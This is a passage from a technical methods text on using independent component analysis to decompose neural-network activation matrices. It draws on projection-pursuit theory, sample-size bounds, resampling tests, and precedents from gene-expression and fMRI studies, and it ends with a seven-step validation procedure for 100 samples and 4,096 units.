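A 1984 theorem by Persi Diaconis and David Freedman appears to contradict all this. Meckes (2008), in *Quantitative Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, summarizes it as saying that if a large number of high-dimensional data vectors have nearly the same length and are nearly orthogonal, most one-dimensional projections of them are close to Gaussian, whatever structure the data have. She also shows that the expected number of random directions we must try before finding a clearly non-Gaussian projection grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, provided that no direction has a very large variance.

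Radojicic and colleagues point out that the two results are compatible. Diaconis and Freedman's theorem describes most projections, while Pires and Branco's guarantees that exceptional ones exist. Trying random directions would rarely find the exceptions, but ICA moves towards them by optimization.

The condition on lengths matters too. Dümbgen and Zerial prove that Diaconis and Freedman's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the lengths vary, a typical projection looks like a mixture of Gaussians with different variances, and such a mixture has heavy tails. Its excess kurtosis is

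3 Var(v)/(E{v})²

where v is the variance of each Gaussian in the mixture. For example, if half the units have a variance of 0.5 and the other half have 1.5, nearly every direction shows an excess kurtosis of about 0.75 over the units. Positive kurtosis is therefore weak evidence for a component unless it exceeds the kurtosis of random directions in the same data.

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, worked out how exceptional the exceptions can be in structureless Gaussian data. The answer depends on the limit of p/N as both numbers grow:

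- If p/N tends to infinity, some projection approximates any distribution at all.
- If p/N tends to a positive constant, some distributions are out of reach, but various non-Gaussian ones remain possible.
- If p/N tends to zero, every projection is Gaussian.

The untruncated example has 41 units per sample. Keeping 10 components lowers p/N to 0.1 across samples and 0.0024 across units. The three cases are defined by limits, so we can't assign a single matrix to any of them, but a decomposition across units is much closer to the safe case. Bickel and colleagues also found that, when p/N tends to a positive constant, projections that use only a few of the p variables all look Gaussian. Standard ICA does not limit its projections to a few variables.

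An algorithm may be unable to find a misleading direction even when one exists. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) study this problem in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, for Gaussian noise in which N/p tends to a constant α. They determine exactly which distributions an algorithm can produce if its output changes at most in proportion to a change in the data, a condition that many gradient-based methods meet. Montanari and Zhou (2024) independently studied a related class of iterative algorithms in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*.

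The simpler version of the result by Huang and colleagues ignores the signs of the projected values. In this version, each attainable distribution is the distribution of a random path's endpoint. Ordinary Brownian motion, whose random steps all have the same typical size, gives a Gaussian endpoint. The algorithm can make the endpoint non-Gaussian only by varying the step size, and the mean squared departure from the Brownian value can't exceed 1/α, which in our notation is k/n across samples and k/d across units, the same two ratios as before. Huang and colleagues suggest that a projection is evidence of real structure only if its distribution lies outside the attainable set.

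### How many observations ICA needs

Avoiding false components is only half of the task. We also want to know how many observations ICA needs to recover true ones.

In *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, Auddy and Yuan (2023) study the standard ICA model, with p whitened mixtures of p independent sources. They assume that every source has excess kurtosis bounded away from zero and infinity, and that moments of order slightly above eight exist.

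With unlimited computing power, a number of observations N proportional to p is enough to estimate the directions. No method can reduce the error, measured as the sine of the angle between the true and estimated directions, below the order of √(p/N). Auddy and Yuan construct a method that achieves this rate, but it is far too slow for practical use.

Recovering the true sources by maximizing the ordinary sample kurtosis requires more than on the order of p² observations, whichever algorithm is used. Well below that number, the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is nearly orthogonal to every true source because of one-sample spikes. If a direction points straight at one observation, that observation alone contributes about p²/N to the kurtosis, which outweighs the contribution of a true source unless N is much larger than p².

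Third, Auddy and Yuan prove that algorithms computing low-degree polynomials of the data, a large class of efficient practical methods, also need about p² observations, up to a logarithmic factor. They then modify FastICA to work with about that many observations, mainly by giving it a better starting direction.

Plain FastICA starts in a random direction and does much worse. Ricci and colleagues analyse a different model, in which one of p directions is non-Gaussian and the rest are Gaussian noise. They prove that FastICA needs on the order of p⁴ observations to find that direction in its first step. In their simulations, FastICA found the direction within a few steps when given p⁴ observations, but its estimate never became better than a random guess when given p².

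The fourth power follows roughly from the update rule, which turns w's coordinate q along a source into κq³. In p dimensions, a random start has a coordinate of about 1/√p, which the update turns into about κ/p^(3/2). Averaging over N observations adds a random error of about 1/√N in each of the p coordinates, so the whole error vector has length about √(p/N). The updated coordinate is as large as this error when N is about p⁴/κ². Between p³ and p⁴ observations, the coordinate still grows with each update, but more slowly. Ricci and colleagues observed slow and erratic recovery with p^3.2 observations.

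Setting p = k, we can convert these rates into the largest number of components that each orientation could support:

| Observations required | Largest k with 100 samples | Largest k with 4,096 units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k, given unlimited computing power | 100 | 4,096 |
| k², for efficient algorithms | 10 | 64 |
| k⁴, for FastICA from a random start | 3 | 8 |

The first row matters little in practice because the matrix has at most 100 components. All the entries are scaling rates without constants, so only the comparison between columns means much. If efficient algorithms needed 10k² observations, the second row would change to 3 and 20. The spike estimate also suggests that the second row is optimistic. At k = 10 across samples and k = 64 across units, the most favourable single observation gives pure noise an excess kurtosis of about 3 or more, as much as a Laplace source has.

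Real data can require fewer observations than these models. When Ricci and colleagues ran FastICA on patches of natural images, on the order of p² patches were enough to recover a non-Gaussian direction. They attribute this to the strong non-Gaussianity of images. The formula p⁴/κ² is consistent with their explanation, since a source with ten times the kurtosis would need roughly a hundredth of the observations.

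Extra dimensions can also make a signal harder to find than theory predicts. Grozavescu and Girolami measured how much they had to amplify a signal before a search over 2 to 32 dimensions could find it. The leading term of their bound predicts that the required amplification grows as the number of dimensions to the power 0.125, but the measured exponent was 0.325. They could not tell whether the true relationship was a power law.

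### Noise affects unit weights more than sample profiles

So far, the theory favours decomposing across units. But ICA across units works on estimated unit weights, and estimating 4,096 weights from 100 samples is hard. The estimated sample profiles are much more accurate, since each of their 100 values can be estimated from 4,096 units.

We can quantify the difference with the spiked covariance model, which adds a single component to uniform noise. Sample i has the activations

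xᵢ = √ℓ sᵢ v + noise

where v contains the true unit weights and has length one, the profile s has variance one over the samples, and the noise is independent in every unit with variance one. The signal strength ℓ is the variance that the component adds along v. At ℓ = 50, it raises the variance of an average unit by only 50/4,096, or about 1.2%.

Suppose that we knew the true profile s. We could then estimate the unit weights by multiplying each sample by its value in s and adding up the results. The sum contains a signal with squared length ℓn² and noise with squared length of about nd. With γ = d/n, the squared overlap between estimated and true weights, meaning the square of the cosine of the angle between them, is

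1/(1 + γ/ℓ)

If instead we knew the unit weights, we could project every sample onto them. Each value in the estimated profile would then have signal variance ℓ and noise variance one, so the squared overlap between the estimated and true profiles would be 1/(1 + 1/ℓ).

In practice we know neither and must estimate both from the SVD. For large n and d, random matrix theory shows that this multiplies both overlaps by the same factor:

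unit weights: (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + γ/ℓ)

sample profiles: (1 − γ/ℓ²)/(1 + 1/ℓ)

At ℓ = 50 and γ = 40.96, the squared overlap is about 0.54 for the unit weights and 0.96 for the sample profiles. Both overlaps fall to zero when ℓ drops to √γ = 6.4. PCA loses components weaker than this, so ICA cannot recover them in either orientation. Grozavescu and Girolami use the same threshold in another form, requiring the number of observations to exceed a multiple of the number of dimensions divided by the squared signal strength.

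The remaining noise makes the estimates look more Gaussian. Grozavescu and Girolami prove that if a share λ of a projection's variance comes from a source with excess kurtosis κ and the rest comes from independent Gaussian noise, the projection's excess kurtosis is λ²κ. If λ is the squared overlap, a component at ℓ = 50 keeps 93% of its excess kurtosis over the samples but only 29% over the units.

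We have to weigh this loss against the smaller sampling error over units. For N independent Gaussian values, the sample excess kurtosis has a standard error of about √(24/N), which is 0.49 for 100 samples and 0.077 for 4,096 units. The next table gives the expected excess kurtosis for a component with κ = 3 on both axes, with the number of standard errors in brackets.

| Signal strength ℓ | Over 100 samples | Over 4,096 units |
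| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.86 (1.8) | 0.04 (0.5) |
| 25 | 2.42 (4.9) | 0.38 (4.9) |
| 50 | 2.79 (5.7) | 0.88 (11.5) |
| 200 | 2.96 (6.1) | 2.06 (26.9) |

Components stand out more clearly over samples when their signal strength ℓ is below about 25, and over units when it is higher. At ℓ = 50, using units gives about a twofold advantage, less than the factor of 6.4 expected from the sampling errors alone.

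This comparison makes the decomposition across samples look better than it is, because the standard errors apply to a direction chosen in advance, while ICA searches for the best one. With 10 components, the best direction in pure noise usually has an excess kurtosis above 3 over 100 samples, so a true component at 2.79 would not stand out. Over 4,096 units, the best direction in noise has an excess kurtosis of roughly 0.2 or slightly more, well below 0.88.

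Assuming the same κ on both axes is also arbitrary. A feature that occurs on a few inputs but involves most of the units has a heavy-tailed profile and nearly Gaussian weights, so only a decomposition across samples could identify it by its kurtosis.

### The effective number of units

Treating a layer's 4,096 units as 4,096 independent observations overstates the amount of independent data, because the units were trained together and many are partly redundant. Researchers can usually draw more samples from the same source, but the layer has no more units to draw.

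For kurtosis, we can calculate what the redundancy costs. The 24 in the standard error is the variance of y⁴ − 6y² + 3 when y is a standard Gaussian variable. If two such variables have correlation r, the corresponding covariance is 24r⁴. The effective number of units is therefore

d²/Σ rᵢⱼ⁴

where rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the noise in units i and j, and the sum includes each unit's correlation of one with itself.

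Weak correlations have little effect because they are raised to the fourth power. Even if every pair of units had a correlation of 0.1 or −0.1, the effective number of units would still be about 2,900 out of 4,096. Strong correlations within groups reduce it much more. If the units form groups of 16 with correlations of 0.9 inside each group, the effective number is only about 380. Similar correlations could easily arise in a convolutional layer with 64 channels at 64 positions, where neighbouring positions often respond to the same part of the image.

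With 380 effective units, the standard error rises from 0.077 to 0.25. If we keep the overlap at 0.54, although correlated noise would change that too, the component at ℓ = 50 is only about 3.5 standard errors from zero over the units, compared with 5.7 over the samples. Correlated units can thus reverse the comparison, at least for a direction chosen in advance.

The same formula applies to samples if they are neighbouring tokens from one text, so analysts should compare effective numbers on both axes.

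### What more units cannot tell us

Analysts usually want a component to apply to inputs beyond the recorded ones, and noise in the unit weights is not necessarily the main obstacle. We can score a new input by projecting its activations onto the estimated weights. At ℓ = 50, the squared overlap between the estimated and true weights is only 0.54, but the squared correlation between the scores and the component's true values is 0.96, because the projection contains 27 times as much signal variance as noise variance.

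This calculation assumes that the new inputs come from the same population as the old ones and that the component behaves the same way on both. We can't test either assumption by recording more units. A feature that occurs on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of being absent from all 100 samples, in which case X contains no trace of it, however many units we record. If a component is active on 5 of 100 randomly chosen inputs, the 95% confidence interval for its overall frequency is about 2% to 11%, and only sampling more inputs would narrow it.

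If two features always occur together in the recorded inputs and their sample profiles are proportional, neither orientation can separate them. Their contributions to X add up to a single profile multiplied by a single set of unit weights, and adding more units does not change this.

A component may rest on very few inputs even if its unit weights are well estimated. Suppose that only one of 100 photographs strongly activates a group of 200 units. A decomposition across units may recover that group accurately, but it can't determine whether the units respond to the dog in the photograph, its blue background or a compression artefact. That requires recording the units' responses to other photographs with each of these features.

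## Simulations and resampling: finding components that do not recur

Theory predicts that ICA with too few observations will return spikes, which are components with one very large value and values near zero elsewhere. In *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, Särelä and Vigário (2003) demonstrated such spikes in artificial signals and in magnetoencephalograms (recordings of the brain's magnetic field). They also found a second kind of overfitting, in which the false components are wider bumps.

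### Spikes and bumps

A simple simulation produces both. It mixes three heavy-tailed signals of 500 values each into 500 recordings and adds very weak Gaussian noise to every recording. ICA then runs on the first 3, 50 or 400 principal components. The last column of the table gives the previous section's estimate of the excess kurtosis of a typical spike in pure noise.

| Components kept | What ICA returned | Excess kurtosis of a typical noise spike |
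| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | all three signals | about 0 |
| 50 | the signals, with more noise | 4.4 |
| 400 | spikes | 317 |

FastICA and a gradient algorithm gave the same pattern, so the choice of algorithm does not explain it. The noise was tiny, but whitening scales every retained direction to the same variance, so with 400 components kept, 397 of the directions that ICA searched were essentially amplified noise.

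If we smooth each recording by replacing every value with an average over ten neighbouring ones, bumps appear. ICA then loses all three signals when we keep 50 components, although keeping 50 was tolerable before smoothing. Smoothing leaves only about 500/10 = 50 independent values, so ICA has roughly as many dimensions as independent observations. Särelä and Vigário argue that the problem is worse for data with a 1/f spectrum, whose power is inversely proportional to frequency, and that the strict ICA model cannot solve it.

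Activations could produce bumps too. In a decomposition across samples, a bump would cover a run of neighbouring tokens, and an analyst might well mistake it for a topic. In a decomposition across units, it would cover a group of redundant units. The order of units in many layers is arbitrary, so these units need not be next to each other, and we can't count on spotting the bump by eye.

Särelä and Vigário's suggested remedies are to make the estimation more robust or to model more of the data's structure. Keeping fewer components is the simplest option. Sebek, Bortel and Sovka instead run ICA on several lower-dimensional subspaces when electroencephalography (EEG) records are short and have many channels (*Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis*, 2018).

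However, Artoni, Delorme and Makeig (2018) report in *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data* that ICA decomposes EEG recordings less well if PCA has reduced their dimension first. EEG recordings usually have far more time points than channels, so they carry less risk of overfitting than our data do, and discarding weak sources matters more. When the 100 samples are the observations, we still have to reduce the dimension.

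### Restarts and ICASSO

FastICA starts from random directions and may stop at a different solution each time. ICASSO, a procedure that brain researchers developed to measure this, works as follows:

1. Run ICA 100 times on the same data with the same k, changing only the random start. This gives 100k components.
2. Compute the correlation r between every pair of components, ignoring its sign.
3. Group the components into k clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar ones.
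4. Give each cluster a stability index, the average |r| within the cluster minus the average |r| between its members and all other components.
5. Take the centre of each cluster as the final component, and rank the components by stability.

An index of 1 means that every run found the same component and that this component is uncorrelated with all the others. ICASSO will reveal a flat search surface, such as the three-sample triangle, because each restart ends at a different direction.

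Restarts test only the optimizer, because every run uses the same matrix. For example, if we don't subtract each unit's mean, nearly every run will find the component created by the earlier unit that stays near 50, so its stability will be close to 1. In a decomposition across samples, a single corrupted input can also create a component that nearly every run finds. Radojicic and colleagues mention the rule of thumb that maximizing kurtosis finds outliers, and the optimizer can easily reach an outlier from almost any starting point.

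### Changing the data

**Bootstrapping** draws as many observations as the original data had, with replacement, and repeats the whole analysis, including the SVD, on each resample. With 100 samples, each sample is missing from 37% of the resamples, so a component that depends on one sample disappears in those. A component that depends on five samples loses all five in only 0.6% of resamples. We match components between resamples by comparing their unit weights, which still have all 4,096 entries.

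A real component can fail this test because each draw contains only about 63 different samples, so ICA overfits more than it did on the original data. If tokens from the same text or positions in the same channel are redundant, we should resample whole texts or whole channels. Otherwise, near-copies of an observation left out of a draw will stay in the data.

**Splitting the samples** gives two sets of 50 with no inputs in common. We decompose each set and match the unit weights as before. Even a real component may match only modestly, because each half has fewer samples. In the earlier example with signal strength ℓ = 50, the squared overlap between estimated and true weights drops from 0.54 with 100 samples to 0.37 with 50. The noise in the two halves is independent, so the expected correlation between the two estimates is also about 0.37, provided that ICA finds the right rotation in both.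 A correlation this size is still strong evidence that the component is real. If the noise is also independent between units, the best chance match between two sets of 10 components is only about 0.04.

**Splitting the units** gives two matrices with the same 100 samples and 2,048 units each, and this time we match sample profiles. In a decomposition across units, the halves contain different observations, so their agreement tests whether the rotation depends on a particular set of units. In a decomposition across samples, agreement means little because the profiles depend only on the inner products between samples, which are nearly the same in both halves. A false one-sample spike will therefore usually appear in both.

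The correlation expected by chance is also much higher here, because both sets of profiles lie in almost the same k-dimensional subspace. If k = 10, the best match for a random direction among 10 orthogonal ones has an average correlation of 0.61. A correlation of 0.6 is therefore no evidence for a component, although 0.37 was strong evidence when we split the samples.

Restarts and unit splits reuse the same inputs, so they can't test whether a component carries over to new ones. Testing that requires **held-out samples**. We can fix the unit weights, project the held-out activations onto them and measure how much variance they capture. This only tests the subspace, since every rotation of the same k directions captures the same total variance. To test the rotation, we can decompose the held-out samples separately and compare the components, or check a prediction. For example, a component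 that supposedly represents animals should score higher on new pictures with animals than on those without. However, if all the animals are outdoors in both the original and the new pictures, the component could pass this test while representing the outdoors.

### Comparing with matched noise

Another approach is to run the same analysis on Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. Any non-Gaussian components ICA finds in this data must come from chance.

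If the samples are independent Gaussian vectors, rotating sample space does not change their distribution, so the k whitened columns point in random directions whatever the covariance. To generate the noise, we therefore only need k random orthonormal columns, centred like the data. Each column has 100 entries for a decomposition across samples or 4,096 for one across units. We can reuse the same noise runs for every layer and stimulus set of the same size.

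Gaussian noise is too easy to beat if some units vary much more than others, since this alone produces heavy tails in nearly every direction. A stricter comparison keeps each unit's distance from the origin in the whitened k-dimensional space, randomizes its direction, and whitens again. This preserves the heavy tails but destroys any streaks, so real data should beat it only if several units line up along the same direction. The unit stuck near 50 fails this test because it is just as extreme in a random direction. A meaningful component that consists of a single unit also fails, so it needs other evidence.

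Brain researchers can also scan a phantom, which is an inert object. Ylipaavalniemi, Mattila and colleagues (2006) did this in *Brains and phantoms*, an ICA study of functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The closest equivalent for an artificial network is a copy with random weights. If a component appears in both the trained network and the random copy, the inputs or the architecture are enough to explain it.

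### What gene expression shows about choosing k

Biologists have long worked with wide matrices, since a gene expression dataset typically measures thousands of genes in tens or hundreds of tissue samples. Genes correspond to units here. In *Determining the optimal number of independent components for reproducible transcriptomic data analysis* (2017), Kairov, Cantini and colleagues applied ICASSO to 37 cancer datasets with 13,027 samples in total. They treated genes as the observations, which corresponds to a decomposition across units. For each dataset, they tried values of k from 2 to 100, or up to 90% of the number of samples in smaller datasets, and ran FastICA 100 times at each value.

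The average stability of all components fell as k grew, but the ten most stable components hardly changed. At high k, a large group of components appeared with stability between 0.2 and 0.4. Kairov and colleagues place their recommended k where this group begins. To find it, they plot stability against rank for every k, fit one steep and one shallow line to the curves, and take the point where the lines cross. This gave a k of 29 for METABRIC, the largest breast cancer dataset, and between 15 and 30 for relatively large datasets. The recommended k depended only weakly on the number of samples.

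**If k is too small**, ICA has fewer components than there are sources and must blend some of them. Blending m sources in equal parts divides their excess kurtosis by m. In *A 1/R Law for Kurtosis Contrast in Balanced Mixtures*, Xiao, Bai and Calhoun (2026) replace m with an effective number of sources, R = 1/Σ wᵢ⁴, for a blend of unit variance with weights wᵢ. Blends are therefore harder to find as well as harder to interpret. In METABRIC, a general immune component was visible from k = 4 and began to split into T-cell, B-cell and myeloid components at k = 30.

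If k is too large, ICA returns more unstable components, many of them dominated by one to three genes, which looks like overfitting. In Gaussian noise the size of one of the larger datasets (20,503 genes), ICA with k = 100 can find a direction that puts a weight of about 10 standard deviations on any chosen gene.

Yet some of these components were real. At k = 100, 98 genes in METABRIC dominated a component in this way, and they overlapped strongly with genes already linked to oestrogen-receptor-positive breast cancer. Several of the components also recurred in independent datasets. The shape of a component is therefore not enough to reject it. In a network, a component dominated by one unit may reflect overfitting or a unit that is meaningful on its own.

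Choosing k too large was less harmful than choosing it too small. About 90% of the components found at the recommended k had a mutual best match at k = 100. The recommended value was sometimes too low. In METABRIC, for example, a known inflammation signal appeared reliably only with more than 38 components. It makes sense to start with the rule's value and then check higher ones.

These values of k may not transfer to networks. With 20,000 genes as observations and 30 components, the ratio of observations to k² is about 22. At the same ratio, 4,096 units would allow about 14 components. But the limit of 30 may reflect how many distinct processes vary between tumours more than any statistical limit, and a network layer could have more or fewer such processes.

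### Do stable components recur in new samples?

Kairov and colleagues also decomposed six breast cancer datasets separately. They counted two components as matching if each was the other's best match and their gene weights correlated above 0.3. The datasets came from different patients and measurement technologies, so this was a demanding test of whether components recur in new samples.

The components most stable over restarts were the most likely to recur in other datasets. Ranking components by kurtosis or explained variance did not predict recurrence nearly as well. Kurtosis probably does worse because it favours components dominated by a single gene.

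Restarts do not change the data, but this result probably occurs because a component with a high, well-separated peak in the contrast function is easy to reach from any start and also survives small changes in the data. The relationship holds on average, and outliers are an exception.

*Assessing reproducibility of matrix factorization methods in independent transcriptomes* (Cantini, Kairov and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to 14 colorectal, 8 breast and 4 ovarian cancer datasets. It compared PCA, non-negative matrix factorization (which allows only non-negative values in both factors), and ICA with and without stabilization by repeated runs. Stabilization made ICA significantly more reproducible between datasets. The study compared patterns over genes, which the group's 2017 protocol obtains by treating genes as the observations. ICA's success on wide gene expression matrices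 is therefore mainly evidence for decomposing across units.

Network researchers can copy this design by recording the same network on several independent sets of inputs. Copying it across different networks is harder because unit 7 in one network generally has nothing to do with unit 7 in another, whereas a gene is the same gene in every patient.

### A procedure for 100 samples and 4,096 units

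The tests below start with the easiest to run and leave the held-out samples for last, because those samples no longer provide an independent check once they have influenced the analysis.

1. Set aside 30 samples at random, keeping tokens from the same text together. Look for extreme units and samples in the other 70, and subtract each unit's mean over samples, then each sample's mean over units.
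2. Run ICASSO for k from 2 to about 30 if units are the observations, and choose the largest k before a big group of unstable components appears. If samples are the observations, start with k = 3, since theory gives little hope of estimating more than a handful.
3. Repeat the analysis on 1,000 sets of matched noise with the same k. Reject a component if its excess kurtosis, ignoring the sign, is below the highest value found in at least 5% of the noise sets. If units are the observations, also run the stricter comparison with randomized directions, and set aside single-unit components that fail it for separate study.
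4. Run ICASSO on some of the noise sets too. Reject a component if its stability is no higher than noise components typically reach. A fixed threshold won't work, because random directions have an average |r| of 0.26 at k = 10 but only 0.08 at k = 100.
5. Delete each of the 70 samples in turn and repeat the decomposition. If a component disappears when one particular sample is missing, reject it as a general feature and treat it as a description of that sample.
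6. Split the 70 samples into random halves several times and match the unit weights. Reject a component if its matches are no better than those between independent noise sets. A real component with ℓ = 50 may reach only about 0.28, because each half has just 35 samples. If units are the observations, split the units as well, and reject a component if its profile matches no better than it would after a random rotation.
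7. Write down what each surviving component represents and which held-out samples should score high on it. Then project the 30 held-out samples onto its unit weights. Reject the interpretation if the predictions do no better than they do after shuffling the scores.

Thirty samples may be too few for the last step. A feature that occurs on 5% of inputs has a 21% chance of being absent from all of them. Its absence would not count against the component, but the analyst would need to find or construct new inputs that contain the feature and similar ones that lack it.

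## Brain recordings with many voxels and few time points or stimuli

Neuroscientists had to choose between decomposing across samples and across units when they first applied ICA to functional MRI, which measures a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of voxels every few seconds. The recording is a wide matrix with one row per image and one column per voxel. They could use temporal ICA to look for independent time courses or spatial ICA to look for independent brain maps.

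### Why the first studies decomposed across voxels

McKeown, Makeig and colleagues chose to make the spatial maps independent in *Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components* (1998). They analysed eight recordings from four people who switched every 40 seconds between an experimental task, such as naming colours in the Stroop test, and a control task. Each recording lasted six minutes and contained 144 images.

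McKeown and colleagues argued for independence over voxels on anatomical grounds. A mental task engages a limited set of brain areas, and these areas should be unrelated to the places where head movement, the pulse or machine noise disturb the signal. They made no assumptions about the time courses and allowed them to correlate, since people may well move their heads whenever the task changes.

They expected the maps to be independent if their active voxels were "sparse and mostly nonoverlapping". Maps that never overlap are dependent, but only weakly if they are sparse. Two independent maps that each cover 5% of the voxels should overlap in 0.25% of them. If they don't overlap at all, their correlation is only about −0.05. For nonoverlapping maps that each cover 30% of the voxels, it would be about −0.43.

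In all eight recordings, ICA found exactly one component whose time course closely followed the alternation between the two tasks. These components were consistent across recordings from the same person, and ICA still found them after noise was added. When McKeown and colleagues added a simulated head movement and a simulated task response to real data, ICA separated the two and recovered the extent of the task-related activity better than PCA did. They note that task-related changes are usually below 10% of the signal, so choosing components by their variance may miss them.

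The other components deserve more caution. McKeown and colleagues extracted 144 components, as many as there were images. By the earlier estimate for a typical spike, a search over 144 dimensions and 10,000 voxels of pure noise can produce an excess kurtosis of about 2. The task-related component is supported by its time course and by its recurrence across recordings, but a component found in only one recording lacks the support of recurrence. Temporal ICA would have revealed nothing about these recordings without truncation.

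### A direct comparison with known answers

In *Spatial and temporal independent component analysis of functional MRI data*, Calhoun, Adali and colleagues (2001) tested both orientations on data where they knew what components to expect. They designed four visual experiments, each meant to produce two components that were dependent in space, in time, in both or in neither. They simulated data for each design and scanned six people.

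| Relation between the two designed components | Spatial ICA | Temporal ICA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dependent in space only | fails | works |
| Dependent in time only | works | fails |
| Dependent in both | fails | fails |
| Uncorrelated in both | works | works |

Each method generally succeeded only where its assumption held. So only one orientation gave the right answer in each of the first two designs, and both did in the last.

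When ICA failed, it still returned components, but they were unrelated to the two that the experimenters had designed. Calhoun and colleagues noticed the failure because they could check the results with a regression on the known stimulus timings. An analyst exploring a network layer usually has no such timings. Agreement between the two orientations is some reassurance but doesn't prove that either is right, and disagreement doesn't show which assumption has failed.

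The comparison involved only two strong, predictable components, so it tested the assumptions more than the effect of sample size. It also shows how much the outcome depends on the stimuli. Researchers studying neural networks can often arrange the stimuli so that the features of interest occur independently.

Temporal ICA depends on the distributions of the time courses as well as their independence. A task that is on half the time and off the other half has a time course with an excess kurtosis of −2. Standard Infomax assumes heavy tails, so it would be a poor choice for such a task even with plenty of images. *A Feature-Selective Independent Component Analysis Method for Functional MRI* therefore used extended Infomax, which can find both flat and heavy-tailed distributions, when applying temporal ICA to a single slice through the visual cortex.

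Simulations can unintentionally favour spatial or temporal ICA. *Performance of Temporal and Spatial Independent Component Analysis* compares the two methods for removing physiological and motion effects, using simulated data with five components of interest whose signals come from a spatial ICA of a real scan. Spatial ICA does not make the time courses independent, so the simulation may put temporal ICA at a disadvantage.

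### Faster scanning and overlapping networks

Spatial ICA has trouble separating brain networks that share many regions. Smith and colleagues (2012), in *Temporally-independent functional modes of spontaneous brain activity*, tried to separate them by their time courses. They recorded people at rest, using scanners that imaged the whole brain much faster than usual.

A ten-minute scan produces 240 images at one every 2.5 seconds, or 750 at one every 0.8 seconds. Smith and colleagues reported 21 temporally independent components. At the k² rate for efficient algorithms, that many components would require at least 441 observations, before allowing for constants, which is more than the slower scan provides. They also reduced the number of dimensions by using spatial ICA to divide the brain into regions before applying temporal ICA to the regions' time courses.

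The default-mode network is a set of regions that are typically more active at rest than during a task. Spatial ICA often returns it as one component, but temporal ICA split it among several of the 21 components. These overlapped in space and fluctuated separately.

Faster scanning adds fewer independent observations than images, because the blood response to a brief burst of neural activity lasts for many seconds. Images taken 0.8 seconds apart therefore record much of the same response. The extra images help average out measurement noise, but scanning for longer or scanning more people records more new brain activity.

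Liu, Chang and Duyn (2013), in *Decomposition of spontaneous brain activity into distinct fMRI co-activation patterns*, also treated images as observations but did not assume independence. They pooled 13,382 images from 102 people at rest, sorted them into 30 clusters by spatial similarity and averaged each cluster. At least four of the resulting patterns resembled the default-mode network but differed in detail; for example, one included the hippocampus and another the neighbouring parahippocampal gyrus. Spatial ICA with 30 components on the same data did not reproduce these distinctions.

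This supports the idea that the default-mode network is not a single unit, but it does not confirm the particular 21 components. Clustering assigns each image to only one pattern, so it can't represent two networks that are active at once. It also divides even a smooth cloud of points into 30 groups if the number of clusters is set to 30. Liu and colleagues chose 30 after comparing it with 20 and 40, and found that several patterns were nearly indistinguishable with 40.

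Another option is to model both axes. In *Large-scale Probabilistic Functional Modes from resting state fMRI*, Harrison, Woolrich and colleagues (2015) describe each component as the product of a map and a time course. They constrain the model with prior knowledge of the blood response and of how people differ, instead of relying on independence along one axis. Network activations have no blood response, but one could model differences between training runs in much the same way as differences between people.

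### Does spatial ICA find independent maps or sparse ones?

Spatial ICA works well on many recordings, but researchers disagree about why. Daubechies and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that Infomax and FastICA succeed because they handle sparse components well. In their synthetic examples, the algorithms could separate sparse components that were not independent, and could fail on independent components that were not sparse. They concluded that better fMRI methods should be built on properties other than independence.

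Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues replied in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does indeed select for maximal independence* (2013) that the synthetic examples did not prove the claim and that the algorithms worked as designed. An ICA algorithm can fail on independent sources because it makes the wrong assumption about their distributions, so such a failure doesn't show that the algorithm selects for something other than independence.

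We can test both arguments on four pairs of artificial maps. In the first three pairs, each voxel is either active or inactive. In the fourth, the active voxels take the values 1 and −1 equally often. An equal blend is the sum or the difference of the two maps.

| The two maps | Independent? | Excess kurtosis of each map | Excess kurtosis of equal blends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each covers 50% of voxels, with chance overlap | yes | −2 | −1 |
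| Each covers 5%, with no overlap | no | 15 | 5 and 7 |
| Each covers 21%, with chance overlap | yes | 0 | 0 |
| Each covers a different half of the voxels | no | −1 | −2 |

The first pair supports Daubechies and colleagues if the algorithm selects only for heavy tails, as standard Infomax and varimax do. Such an algorithm fails to recover the exactly independent maps because it selects the blends, whose excess kurtosis is higher (−1 rather than −2). FastICA with kurtosis recovers the maps because it maximizes the distance of excess kurtosis from zero in either direction.

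In the second pair, the maps are dependent but sparse, and both kinds of algorithm recover them almost perfectly, which also fits the 2009 argument. However, the dependence is so weak that the true maps are close to the most independent ones available, so the example doesn't show whether the algorithms relied on sparsity or independence.

The third pair of maps is independent and far from Gaussian, but an algorithm that relies on kurtosis cannot separate them. The maps are strongly skewed (skewness 1.4), so an algorithm that measures skewness could find them. This supports the 2013 reply, because the failure comes from using kurtosis to measure non-Gaussianity, not from seeking independence.

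The last pair best distinguishes the two explanations. The original maps are sparser, since each is zero on half the voxels, but their sum and difference are independent. FastICA with kurtosis returns the sum and difference, so it does not simply select the sparsest maps. An algorithm that rewards only heavy tails returns the original maps.

Each side is therefore right about some algorithms and some data. Real brain maps often resemble the second pair, where sparsity and independence give nearly the same answer, so spatial ICA's success on them can't settle the dispute. If a decomposition across units returns components that each involve a few units, we can call them sparse, but we need more evidence to call them independent, such as an overlap close to the level expected by chance.

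### A matrix of 165 sounds by 11,065 voxels

The recordings so far had one row for each time point, but data with one row for each stimulus are a closer match to network activations. Norman-Haignere, Kanwisher and McDermott (2015), in *Distinct Cortical Pathways for Music and Speech Revealed by Hypothesis-Free Voxel Decomposition*, played ten people 165 everyday sounds, each two seconds long, and measured the average response of each voxel in and around the auditory cortex. Placing the ten people's voxels side by side gave a matrix of 165 rows and 11,065 columns, the same layout as X.

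They decomposed it across units, looking for voxel weights that were as non-Gaussian as possible. After reducing and whitening the matrix with the SVD, they searched for the rotation with the highest total negentropy. The negentropy of a variable y is

J(y) = H(Gaussian) − H(y)

where H is entropy and the Gaussian has the same variance as y. Since a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance, J is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. Unlike kurtosis, it also detects distributions that are non-Gaussian only because they are skewed.

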